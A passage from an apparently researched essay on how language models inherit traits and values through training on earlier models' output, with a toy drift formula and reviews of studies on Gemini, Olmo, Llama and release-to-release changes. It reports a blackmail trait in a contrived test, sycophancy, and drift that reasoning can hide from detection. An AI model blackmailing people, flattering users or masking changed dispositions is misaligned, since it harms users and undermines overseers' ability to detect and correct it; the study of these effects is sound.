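| 50% | Continued | 81% | 46% | 19% |

A chain trained only on fresh text answered correctly about 55 per cent of the time when nobody moved. Continued chains could do better because each model added what it read to what its predecessors had learned. But they also kept old addresses, and when 40 per cent of the people moved, they gave two to three times as many outdated answers as reset chains.

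Chains that kept training the same model did worse on rare words than chains that reset it to its pretrained state each generation. Le trained OPT-125m on abstracts of research papers that postdated its pretraining, and 30 per cent of the training text was fresh. Late in the reset chains, the model typically gave the correct rare word 38 per cent less probability than a model trained only on fresh text. In the continued chains, the shortfall was 56 per cent and still growing. Continued training gradually overwrites the vocabulary that the model learned in pretraining, which each reset restores.

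Changing attitudes may behave somewhat like the addresses. If public opinion on some question shifted, a continued chain would probably express the old view for longer. The comparison is loose because Le chose invented names so that the model would have no expectations about them, whereas a model has many expectations about moral questions.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how fresh text and a model's own leanings might combine. The numbers are invented. Let v be the level of a trait, such as the share of answers that flatter the user, b the level that learners fall back to, and h the level in human text. A share f of each generation's data is fresh, and r is the share of the difference between v and b that survives a generation without fresh text. Then:

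next v = (1 − f) × [b + r × (v − b)] + f × h

With b at 0.2 and h at 0.6, v approaches these levels in the long run:

| Fresh share f | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

When r is 0.9 and a tenth of the text is fresh human text, the trait moves more than halfway from the learners' level to the human level. Each generation passes on most of what it received, so the influence of the human text builds up. When r is 0.5, the learners undo much of that influence in each generation.

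The first model's level does not affect these long-run results, and its influence on later models fades sooner when fresh text is added. When r is 0.9, ten generations without fresh text leave 35 per cent of the initial distance from the long-run level. That falls to 12 per cent if a tenth of the text is fresh, and to 1 per cent if three tenths is. If a developer had trained the first model to flatter less than people do, adding human text would erase that improvement faster.

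Keeping all the old text, as in the experiment with children's stories, slows the pull towards b but doesn't stop it, because the original text makes up a smaller share of the total with each generation. With the same r of 0.9 and equal amounts of new text per generation, the accumulated text would still be at 81 per cent of its initial distance from b after ten generations, compared with 35 per cent if each generation's text replaced the last.

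Real training may not be linear like this. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it was indistinguishable in behaviour from a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share rose above three quarters, and the change became visible only at 90 per cent. With reasoning switched off, behaviour shifted steadily as the share grew. A chain with such a threshold could stay near one level for many generations and then jump, or end at different levels depending on where it started.

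### A prior that moves

The calculation also assumes that b stays the same. This assumption fails if a new base model's pretraining text includes earlier models' output, as web text now does. The new model may then fall back to a different level from its predecessor, partly because of what that predecessor wrote.

Suppose there is no fresh text, and each new base model's b moves 5 per cent of the way from the old b towards the latest model's v. If b starts at 0.2 and r is 0.9, a chain whose first model has a v of 0.6 ends at 0.34, and one whose first model has a v of 0.9 ends at 0.44. With a fixed b, both would end at 0.2. When b moves, the first model has a permanent effect because it changes what later models are disposed to learn before its influence on v fades.

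A steady supply of human text would again bring all such chains to a common end point, h, because h would be the only fixed quantity in the calculation. But people also change what they write, and some now take their answers from models.

Le analyses this feedback for factual knowledge. In the mathematical model, people either find out a fact for themselves at a cost c, measured as a fraction of what a correct answer is worth, or ask a language model for almost nothing. More people ask the language model as long as doing so leaves them better off, and the text they then write repeats its mistakes. The language model's accuracy settles at 1 − c, or 70 per cent if c is 0.3. If 5 per cent of facts change in each generation and language models copy their training text perfectly, keeping accuracy at 70 per cent requires about 12 per cent of that text to come from people who found out for themselves.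 Le checked these results only in simulations that make the same assumptions.

People may also adopt a model's moral opinions, as in the loop that Qiu and colleagues described. If they do, h moves towards v, and fresh human text does less to limit the chain's drift. With b, h and v all changing, the chain may have no fixed point.

Some evidence suggests that base models from different developers fall back to different levels of a trait. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports preliminary experiments on three traits of Gemini models, including negative emotion, such as distress when a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong. After fine-tuning on data from Olmo, an open model from another developer, the base version of Gemini 3 Flash still expressed more negative emotion than Olmo did. The result does not show whether model-written text in Gemini's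 pretraining data contributed to the difference.

A trait can also reach a new base model through fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash's base model on answers to 10,000 of Olmo's prompts, changing only which model had written the answers. The other two traits, doubting that the year is really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test, both appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a different base model. They largely disappeared when the answers came from other developers' models.

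Filtering the answers hardly helped. Gemini 3 Flash still expressed doubt about the year after the team removed the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date. The doubt disappeared when the team kept those prompts but used Olmo's answers for them. The fine-tuned model apparently needed examples of the alternative behaviour, and without them it produced something close to the old one. A developer who wants to stop a trait from passing to the next model may therefore have to replace the relevant answers instead of deleting them.

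### When a model's values form

If one stage of training sets most of a model's values, the data for that stage matter most to the chain. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models during supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation. At intervals they asked each model 550 questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, on 11 topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

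Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Training on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, made the smallest Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. Another dataset, Alpaca, made the same model 15 points more likely to support immigration. Each shift matched the leaning of its dataset. Of the relevant examples, 72 per cent in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but the model trained on WildChat also picked up GPT-3.5's habit of staying neutral.

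Preference optimisation on two standard datasets usually changed much less. The chosen and rejected answers in those datasets mostly took the same position and differed in style, so they provided little signal for changing the model's position. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that took opposite positions, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way, but training the model towards opposition moved it only part of the way. This helps to explain why traits grew under DPO in the work of Roe and colleagues, where the chosen and rejected answers came from models that differed in the trait.

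Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of the standard datasets as minimal, which understates some of their results. On climate change, one method raised the share of supportive answers by 27 points and another by 20. Preference optimisation can evidently change a model's answers on some topics even with standard datasets.

Supervised fine-tuning also appears decisive for the safety properties of at least one commercial model family. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The released models behaved very similarly to those versions in tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The team does not claim that this holds for other developers' models.

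Human writing may be especially scarce at this stage. Gilestro notes that in some documented cases more than 98 per cent of the alignment data is synthetic. If f were 0.02 and r were 0.9 in the calculation above, the trait would settle at 0.27, much closer to the learners' 0.2 than to the human 0.6. A model pretrained on trillions of words of human text can still get most of its values from answers that another model wrote.

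### Changes between released models

Researchers can also compare successive releases directly. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Ford, Van Doren and Dix gave the same 726 prompts to eight models that accept text and images. Professional testers wrote the prompts to draw out help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour, and human raters judged the answers.

| Earlier model | Later model | Harmful answers, earlier | Harmful answers, later |
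|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The totals combine some changes in opposite directions. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 27 per cent of the prompts with images, up from 9 per cent for GPT-4o, but did slightly better than GPT-4o on prompts with text alone. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often, so part of the rise in harmful answers may come from answering more requests of every kind.

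Ford and colleagues used 17 raters for the earlier models and 12 for the later ones. Stricter raters in the second round could have inflated the later figures but would not explain why two families improved. Two of the later models are also not simple updates, since Pixtral Large is bigger than Pixtral 12B and Qwen Omni belongs to a different product line from Qwen VL Plus.

Other studies have found changes in trustworthiness, politics and morality:

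- *The Moving Target* tested three successive generations of four open model families on five benchmarks related to trust. Scores changed far more between generations than chance would explain. It therefore recommends against carrying an old score forward to a new release.
- *“Turning right”?* (2025) found that newer versions of ChatGPT had moved to the right on a political test, though they remained in its libertarian left quarter.
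- Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models, as Kaplan recounts.

Kaplan objects that studies of this kind do not establish how small a change they could detect. A model can answer the same question differently each time, even without an update. Kaplan cites a 2023 comparison of GPT versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which a single version disagreed with itself in 2.8 to 7 per cent of cases. A difference of a few points between two releases might therefore reflect only this variation, although the larger changes that Ford and colleagues report are harder to dismiss.

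### Why releases do not test iterated learning

Even a real change between two releases may not come from one model learning from another. Ford and colleagues could access the models only through the developers' online interfaces, so they could not examine the training data or methods. The same figures could appear without any inheritance if a developer had bought new human examples, changed the judge in preference optimisation, or decided that the old model refused too many harmless requests.

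Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that a company's larger and more capable models tended to differ more from people in their moral judgements. Newer releases are usually more capable, so a trend across releases could partly be a trend in ability. Newer models are also more likely to reason before they answer, and Kaplan's experiment shows that reasoning can hide a change that is obvious when the model answers without reasoning.

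Agreement between model families is just as hard to interpret. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put survey questions about values to 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other, and the models clustered together. Chains that had all converged on one shared prior would produce this pattern, but so would companies that trained on much the same web pages, copied each other's models and wanted the same polite assistant. Zhang and colleagues attribute the clustering to current alignment practices, but a survey of finished models can't distinguish between these explanations.

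The direction of change also does little to identify the cause. In the comparison by Ford and colleagues, two model families became more harmful and two became less harmful. Separate decisions by developers explain this at least as well as a shared prior does. A shared prior would be more plausible if every family drifted the same way whatever its developer did.

To isolate the effect of iterated learning, a developer would have to train the next release twice from the same base model with the same methods, once on answers from its predecessor and once on answers from people or an unrelated model. The developer would then have to continue both lines for several releases. Google DeepMind's exchange of answers between Gemini and Olmo is the closest experiment to this in a commercial model family, but it covered only three traits and one round of training.
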